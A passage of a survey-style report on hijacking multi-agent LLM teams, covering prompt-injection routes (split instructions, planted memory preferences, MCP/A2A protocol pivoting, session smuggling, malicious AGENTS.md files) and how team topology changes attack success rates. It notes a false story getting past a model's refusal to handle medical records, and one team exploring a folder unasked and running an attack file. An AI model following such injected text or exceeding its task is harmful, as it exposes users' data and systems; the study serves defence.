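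The attacker needs two of the positions described earlier, control over the user's prompt and over the inside of an agent. The harmful instruction only comes together at its destination, so it doesn't travel through the team as an infection does, and a filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong.

Arif and colleagues tested the idea on three small open models, Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with a simulated dispatcher in place of an orchestrator. The average success rate was 23–33% before optimisation and 60–65% after. An attack succeeded if the compromised agent printed a marker string that never appears in its normal output, so the test measured whether the two halves combined, not whether harm followed.

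The simulation makes part of the improvement easier than it might be in practice. The dispatcher sends a request about a user's account to the compromised agent with probability $\alpha$. If the request also contains the trigger, the probability is

$$\min(1, \alpha + \rho)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the trigger raises it from 30% to 80%. The attacker is not supposed to change how the dispatcher works, but the optimisation sets $\rho$, which is how strongly the trigger influences the dispatcher. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their dispatcher is abstract, and it is unclear whether a phrase could influence a real orchestrator this strongly.

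The halves were not always harmless on their own either. After full optimisation, when the agents worked in a chain, the hidden instructions produced the marker without the trigger in 20% of runs on Llama-3-8B, 40% on Gemma-2B and 50% on Mistral-7B. With both halves present, the rates were 80%, 80% and 100%. A developer who repeatedly tested the compromised agent with ordinary requests would therefore have had a good chance of noticing a problem.

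## Demonstrations against released frameworks and products

Arif and colleagues attacked a simulated dispatcher, and most of the other experiments used teams that researchers had assembled for the purpose. Security researchers have also attacked software that anyone can download and products that companies sell. They rarely publish success rates, so it is hard to tell how often their attacks would work, but they usually explain what went wrong. In several cases, an ordinary programming flaw caused much of the damage.

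### Teams built with Google's framework

In July 2025, Trail of Bits released pajaMAS, a set of demonstration attacks on teams built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). The basic version recreates the web attack by Triedman and colleagues, in which the attacker only needs a page that the team will open. ADK gives agents a tool to transfer the conversation to another agent, so the web agent can reach the code agent directly.

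In another demonstration, one web page plants a false user preference and a later page supplies the code. The web agent's tool for saving preferences accepts any text, and ADK's memory feature then adds that text to the agent's context. This moves the planted text from the bottom of Chu's order of precedence, where web pages belong, to the level of the user. Trail of Bits says its demonstration misuses the memory feature by writing untrusted text straight into it. The fault is therefore partly in the sample team and not only in Google's framework.

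A longer version of the attack steals data. After saving the false preference, the web agent opens a page of medical records, which stay in its context. It then opens a page with an unfinished program, completes the program with the records, and passes it to the code agent, which sends the records out. The model may refuse to handle the records, but Trail of Bits says a false story about what they are can overcome the refusal.

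The most elaborate demonstration uses a cycle, in which each of two agents can give work to the other:

1. The user asks for a summary of the attacker's page, which contains a program.
2. The web agent passes the program to the code agent, which runs it. The program creates a new web page and starts a server for it.
3. A comment in the program tells the code agent to send the web agent to the new page.
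4. The web agent opens the new page and saves a preference for passing on any code it finds.
5. The user later asks about an unrelated page that contains code, and the web agent passes that code on too.

With $p$ for the attacker's page and $p'$ for the new one, the first four steps leave the trace

$$A_{\text{web}}^{\text{read}(p)} \to A_{\text{code}}^{\text{run}(p)} \to A_{\text{web}}^{\text{read}(p')} \to A_{\text{web}}^{\text{save}(p')}$$

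The attacker's program has already run by the second action, so the attacker needs the cycle only to make the attack last. The saved preference remains after the program has finished, and blocking the attacker's website no longer removes it. The web agent also got the preference from a page its teammate had created, so a filter that trusts the team's output would let it through.

Trail of Bits built the teams itself and doesn't name the backbone model. The demonstrations show that a developer can build a vulnerable team with ADK, but not how many of Google's customers have done so. They also don't identify a single bug for Google to patch, although Trail of Bits considers most current frameworks insecure by default. The pages and medical records were test material, so nobody lost any data.

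### AutoJack and the browsing agent

AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface for building and trying out AutoGen teams. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack in which a web page could use AutoGen Studio to start any program on a developer's computer. The attack used AutoGen Studio's support for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. AutoGen Studio could start an MCP server, a program that provides such tools, on request.

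The attack required the developer to be running AutoGen Studio and a browsing agent on the same computer, and the agent to open the attacker's page. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio and named a program to start, as if it were an MCP server. AutoGen Studio started the program with the developer's permissions. Microsoft's researchers tested this with a small application that summarises web pages using AutoGen's ready-made browsing agent. Within seconds of the agent opening the page, the computer's calculator appeared on the screen, though an attacker could have chosen a more harmful program.

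The attack combined three weaknesses:

| What AutoGen Studio did | What went wrong | Role of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted MCP connections only from the same computer | The agent's browser runs on that computer | Brings an outside page past the check |
| Skipped its usual login check for MCP connections | The code for those connections was supposed to do its own check, but did not | None |
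| Took the name of the program from the connection request | It did not check that the program was an MCP server | None |

All three are listed in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The missing login check and the unchecked program name are conventional flaws, and a malicious program with access to the connection could also have exploited them.

Microsoft doesn't fully explain how the attacker's page got past the same-computer check. A browser normally labels a connection like this with the address of the page that opened it, so the page should fail the check whether a person or an agent is using the browser. Microsoft says the agent's browser passes, but doesn't explain why its label would be different. It also calls the test a "controlled local proof of concept". If the researchers hosted the attacker's page on the same computer, that would explain why it passed, and the attack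 might be harder to carry out from a remote website.

AutoJack doesn't need to deceive the agent's model. If the user supplies the link, the agent opens the page as instructed and the script carries out the rest of the attack. Otherwise, the attacker could use prompt injection to steer the agent to the page. Microsoft says its filter for injected prompts could catch the injection, but not the script. The agent is a confused deputy because the attacker benefits from its position on the developer's computer. But no agent misleads another, so AutoJack is weak evidence that the hijacking seen in the laboratory carries over to real teams.

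AutoGen Studio's maintainers fixed the last two weaknesses. The program's details must now be on the server before the connection opens, so a web page can no longer supply them as it connects, and the normal login check now covers MCP. Microsoft inspected the published package and found that it had never included the vulnerable connection. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its latest source code after the MCP feature was added and before the fix were exposed. Microsoft reports no attacks on them, but it published log searches they can use to check for one.

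### Instructions relayed across protocols

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, reported several cases in 2026 that combine a deceived agent with a conventional flaw. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, says he demonstrated attacks on systems connected with six organisations: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7 (a security company), Weaviate (which makes databases for AI applications), the French government's digital service and the US federal government. He found the problems over five months, according to the news site Infobae.

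Mohiuddin calls the method "protocol pivoting", because the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust it creates to act through another. In June 2026, he explained it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, by Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes four steps:

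1. An agent reads content that contains the attacker's instruction.
2. The agent follows it and uses an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. The agent passes a task to another agent over A2A, and the second agent gives the task the same trust as the first agent.
4. The second agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

This is possible because the application that runs the agent relies on the MCP server to limit what its tools can do, while the server relies on the application to check requests before sending them. If neither does so, the attacker's text reaches the tool unchecked. An earlier preprint, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), also covers the opposite direction, in which a malicious agent impersonates another over A2A to gain access to MCP tools.

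The best-documented case is a server-side request forgery flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker cannot reach directly. The Toolbox cleaned up the text it received but followed redirects without checking where they led, so a request to a permitted address could end at an internal service. The flaw was rated 8 out of 10 for severity, and Google fixed it by listing permitted address ranges and blocking unsafe ones.

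The public vulnerability records appear to describe the same flaw, since the product, mechanism and rating all match. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of the Toolbox as affected and says the harmful input could come from an attacker or a malicious prompt. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, dates the disclosure to 31 July. Under its rating, an attacker needs no account and no action by a user. The rating also marks exploitation as "unreported", meaning that those who set it knew of no attempts to use the flaw.

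Rapid7's flaw was rated only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. Similar trust errors can cause different amounts of damage, depending on what the tool can reach. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, says that MCP servers store each agent's credentials, so a forged request from such a server could be very useful to an attacker.

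The news reports give ratings and fixes only for Google and Rapid7, so the other four cases are harder to assess. Mohiuddin's draft doesn't supply the missing details. By June, he had tested his automated scanner only on servers built to contain the flaws, and Syed describes testing it on production systems as future work. The demonstrations in the news reports may have gone further, but a system "connected with" a bank could be anything from its main network to a small open-source project.

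### Is protocol pivoting just prompt injection?

Markus Vervier, of the security company X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a kind of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack begins, since the first agent follows hostile content it has read. Trail of Bits and the Cornell Tech researchers have a similar disagreement over whether hijacking is a new class of attack.

Mohiuddin, however, makes the more specific claim that the second system accepts a request from an internal agent that it might reject if the attacker made it directly. A researcher could test this by sending the same request both ways and comparing how often it succeeds, which is the measure $E(q)$ applied to a real product. Without those success rates, protocol pivoting plausibly describes the attack's route, but nobody can say how much the internal agent's identity helps.

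The name made little difference to Google's repair. The Toolbox now checks the destination whether the request comes from an uncompromised agent, a hijacked one or a person. A filter for injected text would have blocked only some of the ways to trigger the flaw. But the repair does not stop agents from relaying a hostile instruction to each other, so the same instruction could still reach another tool with a different flaw.

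A commercial product may fail less often than the laboratory teams did, because its tools may not be able to carry out the harmful step. Triedman and colleagues gave their teams an agent that could run any program, so deceiving the orchestrator was enough to cause serious harm. In the Toolbox, the attacker also needed a tool that followed unsafe redirects.

### Conversations with an outside agent

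An attacker can also offer an agent as a service and wait for other agents to contact it. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an attack of this kind called agent session smuggling. It uses A2A sessions, in which two agents remember their earlier messages to each other.

PECB, an organisation that certifies security professionals, describes the attack as starting when the user's agent opens a normal session and sends the outside agent a request. While working on the request, the outside agent adds extra instructions over several turns, then returns the answer the user expected. The user sees only that answer and has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

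A malicious agent can change its approach after each reply and build up trust during the conversation, which a web page with fixed text can't do. Proof of identity wouldn't help much, because the outside agent really is the one that the user's agent contacted. The mistake is to let an agent give instructions just because it is a working partner. Unit 42 says that A2A itself has no vulnerability, so its developers have nothing to patch in the protocol.

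The attacker still has to get other agents to open a session. In A2A, agents advertise their skills in short descriptions called agent cards. LevelBlue, another security company, describes how a malicious agent could abuse its card to be assigned every task. Together, the two attacks would let an outsider attract work and then manipulate the agent that assigned it. The risk is lower when the developer chooses all the agents than when a team looks for partners on an open network.

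### Coding agents that work in stages

Commercial coding agents can fail in a similar way when one stage of a program trusts an earlier stage's output. Elad Meged, of the security company Novee, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own code repositories, using the agents' default settings. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes the results.

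In one attack, an outsider proposes a code change with a neat bug report that contains a few commands. The agent reads the report and asks to run the commands, and an approval step allows them because they look safe. Another step posts the output in the public discussion, which can expose a secret even though each decision seems reasonable by itself. Meged says prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and the real flaws were in how the surrounding software determined what to trust.

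| Product | What went wrong | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Action | The automated workflow revealed secrets | Patched each flaw and paid Meged several times |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The software ignored a restriction that the operator had set | Published an advisory with a severity rating of 10 out of 10 |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | One stage treated files from an earlier stage as trusted | The report gives no comparable detail |

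The Codex result is the closest to hijacking a team of agents. Codex's stages share a workspace, so text that an attacker gets into a file at one stage can look like the product's own work at the next. Much the same can happen when an orchestrator reads a web agent's report.

Anthropic's repairs also show why fixing one flaw at a time can be slow. Meged says that each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he also learned from each one where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server or leaving a trace in the logs. He praises Anthropic's response but thinks paying for separate bugs makes a shared weakness look solved. Google called its change an "Update to the Trust Model", which he considers a more accurate description. These tests reached real companies, but Meged reported the flaws instead of exploiting them.

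### Evidence from real attacks

The clearest report of a real attack involves a single coding agent, not a team. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with that name to give coding agents instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious package and send out session tokens, which can give an attacker access to accounts where the user is logged in.

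An agent working in the folder takes the file's text for the developer's own instructions because of the file's name, so this is impersonation in the strict sense, though it requires no second agent. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It doesn't know how the file got into the folder, but suspects that a browser downloaded it automatically from a compromised website. The researchers repeated the attack on Codex and Claude Code and say there is no bug to patch because both products are meant to follow such files.

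Attackers are also publishing tools that contain instructions for agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers OX flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Of the flagged agent skills, which are add-on packages that teach an agent a task, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 0% ran code on installation or loading.

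The percentages cover only components that OX had already flagged, so they don't measure how common malicious tools are overall. They also don't measure how many people used the tools, and OX sells protection against them. But the percentages suggest attackers have noticed that a sentence addressed to an agent can serve the same purpose as a malicious program. The publisher controls the machines that 67% of the servers run on, which makes those servers hard to inspect.

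A real attack on a team could easily go unreported. Infobae points out that each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended, so the system raises no obvious alarm. The user may also receive a correct answer, as in many of the hijacked runs in ACIARENA. But attackers may have little reason to target teams for now, since a single coding agent can often read outside content and is allowed to run programs.

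## How the arrangement of agents changes the outcome

A team's topology is the set of rules for which agents can send messages to which, and for how the team chooses who acts next. The choice of topology can double an attack's success rate, but researchers have not found one that is safest against every attack. Which topologies are safer depends on the attacker's text, how it reaches the team and the model that runs the agents.

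### One false error, three ways to choose the next agent

Triedman and colleagues gave three AutoGen teams the same agents but varied how each team chooses which agent acts next. Magentic-One's orchestrator chooses using a plan and ledgers, Selector's model chooses without them, and Round-Robin follows a fixed order. Because little else differs between the teams, this is the best-controlled comparison of arrangements in a released framework.

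Besides the local file, the researchers delivered the false error through a web redirect, a page that tells the team to download such a file and view it. These are the success rates, with averages worked out from the four models, all from 2024:

| Model | File, Magentic-One | File, Selector | File, Round-Robin | Redirect, Magentic-One | Redirect, Selector | Redirect, Round-Robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
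| GPT-4o | 97% | 95% | 87% | 58% | 65% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 70% | 68% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 70% | 77% | 88% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 20% | 0% | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| **Average** | **58%** | **64%** | **58%** | **67%** | **70%** | **77%** |

With GPT-4o, Magentic-One is the team most vulnerable to the file attack but least vulnerable to the redirect attack. It is the most vulnerable to both attacks with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the least vulnerable to both with GPT-4o mini. A developer who tested only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about which arrangement to use.

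The paper's summary gives averages of 67%, 70% and 77% for the file and 58%, 64% and 58% for the redirect. These are the averages above with the file and redirect reversed, so the researchers probably swapped the columns by mistake.

The tests also included a single web page that held both the false error and the program, and a screenshot of the redirect page. Averaged over all four kinds of input and all four models, the attack succeeded in 44% of runs in Magentic-One, 46% in Selector and 47% in Round-Robin. The kind of input mattered far more than the choice of team. Averaged over the three teams, the success rate was 21% for the single page and 71% for the redirect.

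A longer route to the harmful action doesn't always protect a team. The second half of the redirect is the local-file attack, and with GPT-4o the redirect succeeds less often than the local file alone. But with GPT-4o mini in Magentic-One, the redirect succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 35% for the local file. Perhaps a team that has just followed a page's instructions to fetch a file treats running it as the next step of the same job.

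The arrangement had a larger effect when the user openly asked for a reverse shell. Magentic-One opened one in 26% of runs, Round-Robin in 6% and Selector in 1%. These results provide little evidence about GPT-4o, because Gemini accounted for 61 of the 67 cases in which a shell was opened across all the teams tested with both companies' models. Magentic-One's rate may be higher because its orchestrator makes a new plan after each failure, which gives the request more chances to succeed.

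CrewAI and MetaGPT are harder to compare because their agents and prompts also differ. With GPT-4o, CrewAI ran the attacker's code in 68% of local-file runs and 62% of redirect runs. MetaGPT's Data Interpreter looked like the safest system in the study when the attack used a local file, running the code in 8% of runs, but it ran the code in 90% of redirect runs.

### Planted orders and the value of a plan

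Kavathekar and colleagues ran each of their six attacks in three AutoGen arrangements. Their Swarm team, in which the active agent hands over to the next, takes the place of Selector. Averaged over ten models, none newer than 2025, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Magentic-One | Round-Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt claims false authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
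| The user's prompt contains an added harmful order | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| A tool's output contains a harmful order | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents conspire | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Two agents contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |

False authority works about equally well in every arrangement. Agents and orchestrators alike treat the user's prompt as their task, so they have no reason to bypass a claim made there. Orders in the user's prompt succeed less often in Swarm, mostly because GPT-4 and the two Gemini models refused many of them. The orders succeeded 82% of the time on average with the other seven models in Swarm.

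Arrangement has its strongest effect in the study in the third row, where moving from Magentic-One to Round-Robin doubles the success rate of orders planted in a tool's output. The pattern is also unusually consistent, as Magentic-One has the lowest rate with nine of the ten models and ties with Round-Robin on GPT-4.

With GPT-4o, Magentic-One carried out 8% of the planted orders, compared with 50% for Round-Robin. It also called 79% of the tools that ordinary tasks required, compared with 49% for Round-Robin, so its resistance isn't explained by an inability to do much, as it is for some teams. That explanation is more plausible for some of the open models. With Mixtral-8x7B, Magentic-One called only 30% of the tools it needed, compared with 69% for Round-Robin.

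GPT-4o in Magentic-One therefore looks very safe in this test, although the same combination ran the Cornell Tech file 97% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and tools, but the orchestrator's plan probably explains part of the contrast. An order to use an unrelated tool doesn't advance the plan, so the orchestrator is unlikely to assign it. A false error looks like an obstacle, which the orchestrator is supposed to remove. If this is right, a plan helps a team resist text that pulls it away from its task, but may make it more vulnerable to text that offers a way to finish the task.

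The low rates for conspiring agents may understate the harm. An attack counts as successful only if both agents complete their parts, but one agent's part alone may harm the victim. When Kavathekar and colleagues counted the runs in which at least one of the agents used its harmful tool, the averages rose to 22% in Magentic-One, 34% in Round-Robin and 22% in Swarm.

### CrewAI's lead over AutoGen

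Kavathekar and colleagues also conclude that CrewAI teams are safer than AutoGen teams. They base this on a safety score, which combines the four grades they give to each run. With $G_1$ for the percentage of immediate refusals, $G_2$ for delayed refusals, $G_3$ for attacks that fail without a refusal and $G_4$ for attacks that succeed, the score for one attack is

$$G_1 + 0.5\,G_2 - 0.5\,G_3 - G_4$$

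The score is rescaled to run from 0 to 100 and averaged over the six attacks. There is no separate grade for a team that ignores a planted order and finishes the user's task. Such a run would seem to fall under $G_3$, which lowers the score, so a team would score higher for refusing the order than for ignoring it.

The average for CrewAI is 37.1 with a manager agent and 36.0 with a fixed sequence of tasks. But one model, Llama-3.1-8B, has scores that look nothing like the others:

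| Model | CrewAI, manager | Magentic-One | CrewAI, sequence | Round-Robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.0 | 41.2 | 34.8 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 30.1 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 22.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 28.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1 | 26.4 | 15.5 | 18.5 |
| **Average of these six** | **30.5** | **30.9** | **26.7** | **21.3** |
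| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9 | 32.3 | 91.5 | 13.9 |
| **Average of all seven** | **37.1** | **31.1** | **36.0** | **20.2** |

Without Llama, the calculation for CrewAI with a manager is

$$\frac{41.69 + 35.02 + 30.14 + 28.34 + 20.47 + 27.09}{6} = \frac{182.75}{6} \approx 30.5$$

and for Magentic-One with the same six models it is

$$\frac{36.52 + 41.20 + 27.21 + 28.03 + 25.85 + 26.43}{6} = \frac{185.24}{6} \approx 30.9$$

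CrewAI goes from six points ahead to less than half a point behind, so the study gives no good reason to call it safer among teams that have a central agent.

The fixed-order teams are different. CrewAI keeps a lead over Round-Robin there, since

$$\frac{160.38}{6} \approx 26.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{127.65}{6} \approx 21.3$$

and it scores higher with five of the six models. Swarm, however, averages 27.7 with these models, so AutoGen also has an arrangement without a central agent that does as well.

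Kavathekar and colleagues attribute CrewAI's higher scores to a design in which developers assign tasks to agents in advance. That could well help in the fixed sequence, where an agent with a defined task has less reason to act on a stray instruction. However, Llama scores 91.5 in CrewAI's sequence and 13.9 in AutoGen's Round-Robin, even though both use a fixed order. The researchers attribute Llama's high scores mostly to refusals, but a difference that large with the same model suggests that the frameworks' prompts or the way they present tools also matter, not just the order of turns.

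CrewAI has a clearer advantage in ordinary work. With the same six models and no attack, CrewAI's team with a manager called 63% of the tools it needed, compared with 50% for Magentic-One. CrewAI's fixed sequence called 75%, compared with 54% for Round-Robin. These numbers are a decent reason to choose CrewAI, but more for usefulness than for safety.

### An attacker in the centre or at the edge

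Those comparisons change the team without systematically moving the attacker. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, put one malicious agent in different places among six agents. In a star, one agent at the hub exchanges messages with all the others, called leaves, which communicate only through it. In a complete network, every agent communicates with every other.

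The agents answer multiple-choice questions and then discuss them for ten rounds. The malicious agent receives a wrong answer and instructions to keep defending it. The questions test either common sense or the choice of a suitable software tool, but the agents never use the tools. The researchers ran six models from 2025 and 2026, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

They used only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. The success rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one:

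| Position of the malicious agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 65% |
| Any place in a complete network | 33% |
| Leaf of a star | 24% |

The order was the same across the model families. Abedini and colleagues conclude that stars, which are common in teams with an orchestrator, have a smaller safety margin than complete networks. That follows only if the attacker is likely to get the hub. If a random one of the six agents in the star is malicious, the expected rate is

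$$\frac{1 \times 65\% + 5 \times 24\%}{6} \approx 31\%$$

which is about the same as in the complete network. The star concentrates the danger in one agent more than it adds to it. This is what people mean when they call an orchestrator a single point of failure.

An attacker who relies on outside content usually starts at a leaf, because the agents that open web pages and files tend to be leaves, while the orchestrator's instructions come from the developer. For the rainfall page, 24% is therefore the more relevant figure for a star, and the star looks somewhat better than the complete network.

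### Why the hub has so much influence

Abedini and colleagues explain the ranking with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists devised to describe how people in a group change their opinions. In each round, agent $i$ forms a new opinion from its first opinion $s_i$, its current opinion $b_i(t)$ and its neighbours' opinions:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

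Here $\gamma_i$ measures how firmly the agent holds to its first opinion, $\alpha_i$ how firmly it holds to its current one, and $w_{ij}$ how much weight it gives to neighbour $j$. The researchers fitted the formula afterwards to the probabilities that the agents stated in each round; the agents did not calculate it themselves. It accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the type of question.

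Once the discussion settles, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ combine into one number, $\psi$, which is the pull of the neighbours on an agent's final opinion. At $\psi = 0$ an agent ignores them, and at $\psi = 1$ it keeps nothing of its own. If a malicious hub never changes its mind, its share of the average final opinion among $N$ agents is

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

The first term is the attacker's own opinion. The second comes from the other agents, each of which moves a fraction $\psi$ of the way towards the hub, because the hub is the only agent it hears from. For a leaf that receives weight $w$ from the hub, the share is

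$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{w\,\psi\,\big(1 + (N-2)\psi\big)}{N\big(1 - \psi^2(1-w)\big)}$$

A malicious leaf shares influence over the hub with the other leaves, and its message weakens twice on the way to another leaf. With six agents, $\psi = 0.5$ and equal weights ($w = 0.2$), the malicious leaf's opinion makes up 12.5% of the honest hub's final opinion and about 6% of each other leaf's. The attacker's share of every honest agent's final opinion is about 17% in a complete network and 50% when the attacker is the hub of the star.

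These assumptions also show what happens in a larger team:

| Position of the attacker | Share of the average opinion, 6 agents | Share of the average opinion, 60 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 51% |
| Complete network | 31% | 3% |
| Leaf of a star | 23% | 2% |

In the experiments, going from four agents to eight generally lowered the attack's success rate, but it helped least when the attacker was at the hub. Adding agents reduces the attacker's influence when it is one of many sending messages, but barely does so when it controls the only route between the others.

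How much agents trust each other can matter as much as which agents are connected. Abedini and colleagues gave each agent a trust score based on ten practice questions and told the others to rely on agents with high scores. With GPT-5 mini, this lowered the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%. But an attacker who answered the practice questions honestly earned a high score, which gave it something like a hub's influence without changing its position in the network, and it then succeeded 83% of the time. When the system kept updating the scores on randomly chosen questions, the rate fell to 35%, still above the 19% without scores.

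The study has an important limit for hijacking because it measures how many agents change their minds, and an attacker who wants to run a program needs to persuade only the agents on the path to the code runner. A leaf agent that convinced only the orchestrator would score poorly in this experiment but would still take over the user's computer.

### Stars and chains in a two-part attack

Arif and colleagues also compared network shapes, using their attack that hides half of an instruction in the user's request and half in a compromised agent. Besides a star and a chain, they tried a directed acyclic graph, in which messages can branch and merge but never loop back. Before the researchers optimised the attack, it succeeded at these rates:

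| Model | Star | Chain | Directed acyclic graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **30%** | **30%** |

They say that attacks on stars often have high success rates even without optimisation, whereas the other shapes hinder the attack because each hand-off adds uncertainty. Their table doesn't support this, since the star has the lowest average success rate, and the graph is the most vulnerable shape with one model and the least vulnerable with another. A further test averaged results over three settings for how strongly the trigger attracts the dispatcher. The rates were again close, at 50% for the star, 52% for the chain and 57% for the graph.

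The shape may have made so little difference in the simulation because the researchers set the dispatcher's probabilities themselves and kept the same routing rules throughout. In a real team, the shape would affect how likely the two halves are to meet. So these results are weak evidence for any ranking, including the one the researchers suggest.

### The same network with different roles

An and colleagues argue that a network's topology alone is not enough to judge its safety. They tested CORBA, the attack that keeps agents sending one another useless messages, on several topologies with several sets of roles, including three sets written by GPT-4o. In a single topology, the attack succeeded almost every time with some sets of roles and rarely with others. Changing the topology while keeping the roles also changed the result, but in no consistent direction.

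This is the most direct evidence that a team's safety doesn't depend only on how its agents are connected. It covers only one attack, CORBA, which stops a team from working rather than making it do something else. But role descriptions tell agents whose requests to accept and what to pass on, so they probably matter for other attacks too. Similarly, when Abedini and colleagues kept the network fixed and told the honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive, the attacker generally succeeded less often, although the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, improved only a little.

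The kind of work matters as well. In the larger benchmark by An and colleagues, attackers tried to hijack the same teams in four domains, with GPT-4o mini running the agents:

| Domain | AutoGen pair | Self Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19% | 28% |
| Programming | 81% | 95% |
| Science | 50% | 17% |
| Medicine | 47% | 15% |

The AutoGen pair is safer in mathematics and programming, and Self Consistency is much safer in science and medicine, possibly because those two subjects use multiple-choice questions. The agent that combines Self Consistency's five answers can then follow the majority and discard what the dissenting agent wrote. Combining five programs is less like taking a majority vote, so the result can include a harmful extra function alongside a correct solution.

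An and colleagues also compare AgentVerse with CAMEL, two teams of four agents that each include a critic. CAMEL resists hijacking much better, which they present as proof that teams of similar complexity can differ greatly in safety. The comparison is less convincing than the experiment with CORBA, because CAMEL fails at most of its ordinary work. When the attacker's goal is disruption, CAMEL is in fact the weaker team in three of the four domains:

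| Domain | Disruption succeeded, CAMEL | Disruption succeeded, AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37% | 55% |
| Programming | 59% | 46% |
| Science | 29% | 11% |
| Medicine | 31% | 18% |

The researchers think critics generally make a team safer. They say CAMEL's critic limits the spread of harmful content because it communicates in only one direction, while AgentVerse's critic exchanges too many messages with the other agents to contain it. This explanation is reasonable, but it is still a guess, because only two of the teams have critics and those two differ in many other ways.

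A critic is also a risk. When GPT-4o ran CAMEL's agents, corrupting the critic was the most effective way to hijack the team. Corrupting the task specifier worked best for causing disruption, and corrupting the assistant worked best for obtaining confidential information. A team can therefore have a different single point of failure for each kind of attack, and it need not be the central agent.

### The route to the code runner

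For an attack like the one on the rainfall page, the arrangement determines which decisions have to go wrong between the web agent's report and the running program. Suppose that only the code agent can run programs, and that the hostile text has reached the team's history:

| Arrangement | What has to happen before the program runs |
|---|---|
| Round-Robin | The code agent acts on the text when its turn comes |
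| Selector | The selecting model picks the code agent, which acts on the text |
| Swarm | The web agent hands over to the code agent, which acts on the text |
| Magentic-One | The orchestrator believes the report and assigns the program, and the code agent runs it |

Round-Robin has the fewest obstacles. If every decision went the attacker's way 56% of the time, which is Round-Robin's rate for planted orders in the TAMAS benchmark, an arrangement with two independent decisions would fail in

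$$0.56^2 \approx 31\%$$

of cases. Magentic-One's 27% is close to that. Swarm's 52% is not, so counting decisions can't be the whole explanation. Swarm's agents share the full message history, and an agent that reads a planted order may already have the harmful tool itself, in which case it doesn't need to hand over to anyone.

The agents' decisions aren't independent. Once Magentic-One's orchestrator treats a false error as real, it passes the attacker's request to the code agent with its own authority, which may be why the local-file attack worked so well on a team with a central planner. Routing requests through the orchestrator protects the team only when the orchestrator questions the error.

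Where the developer puts the dangerous tool can therefore matter more than the shape of the network. If the web agent can run programs itself, every step in the table disappears in all four arrangements. If no agent can run programs, the team is safe from this harm whether it is a star or a chain, but an attacker could still steal data through its other tools.

How freely a team can explore also affects which attacks can reach it. In one AutoGen run, Triedman and colleagues asked a team to describe a harmless file in a folder that also held several attack files. The team described the file, then explored the folder without being asked, found one of the attack files and ran it.

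## Whether more capable models make a team harder to hijack

A more capable backbone model, the language model that runs an agent, may be better at noticing that a message is false and ignoring it. But if it accepts the message, it is also better at carrying out what the attacker wants, such as downloading a program, saving it in the right place and running it. Whether a more capable model protects the user depends on which effect is larger.

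The most useful comparisons are between a larger and a smaller model from the same developer and generation, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These come closest to isolating the effect of capability, though the developer may also give the two models different safety training.

### Acceptance and completion

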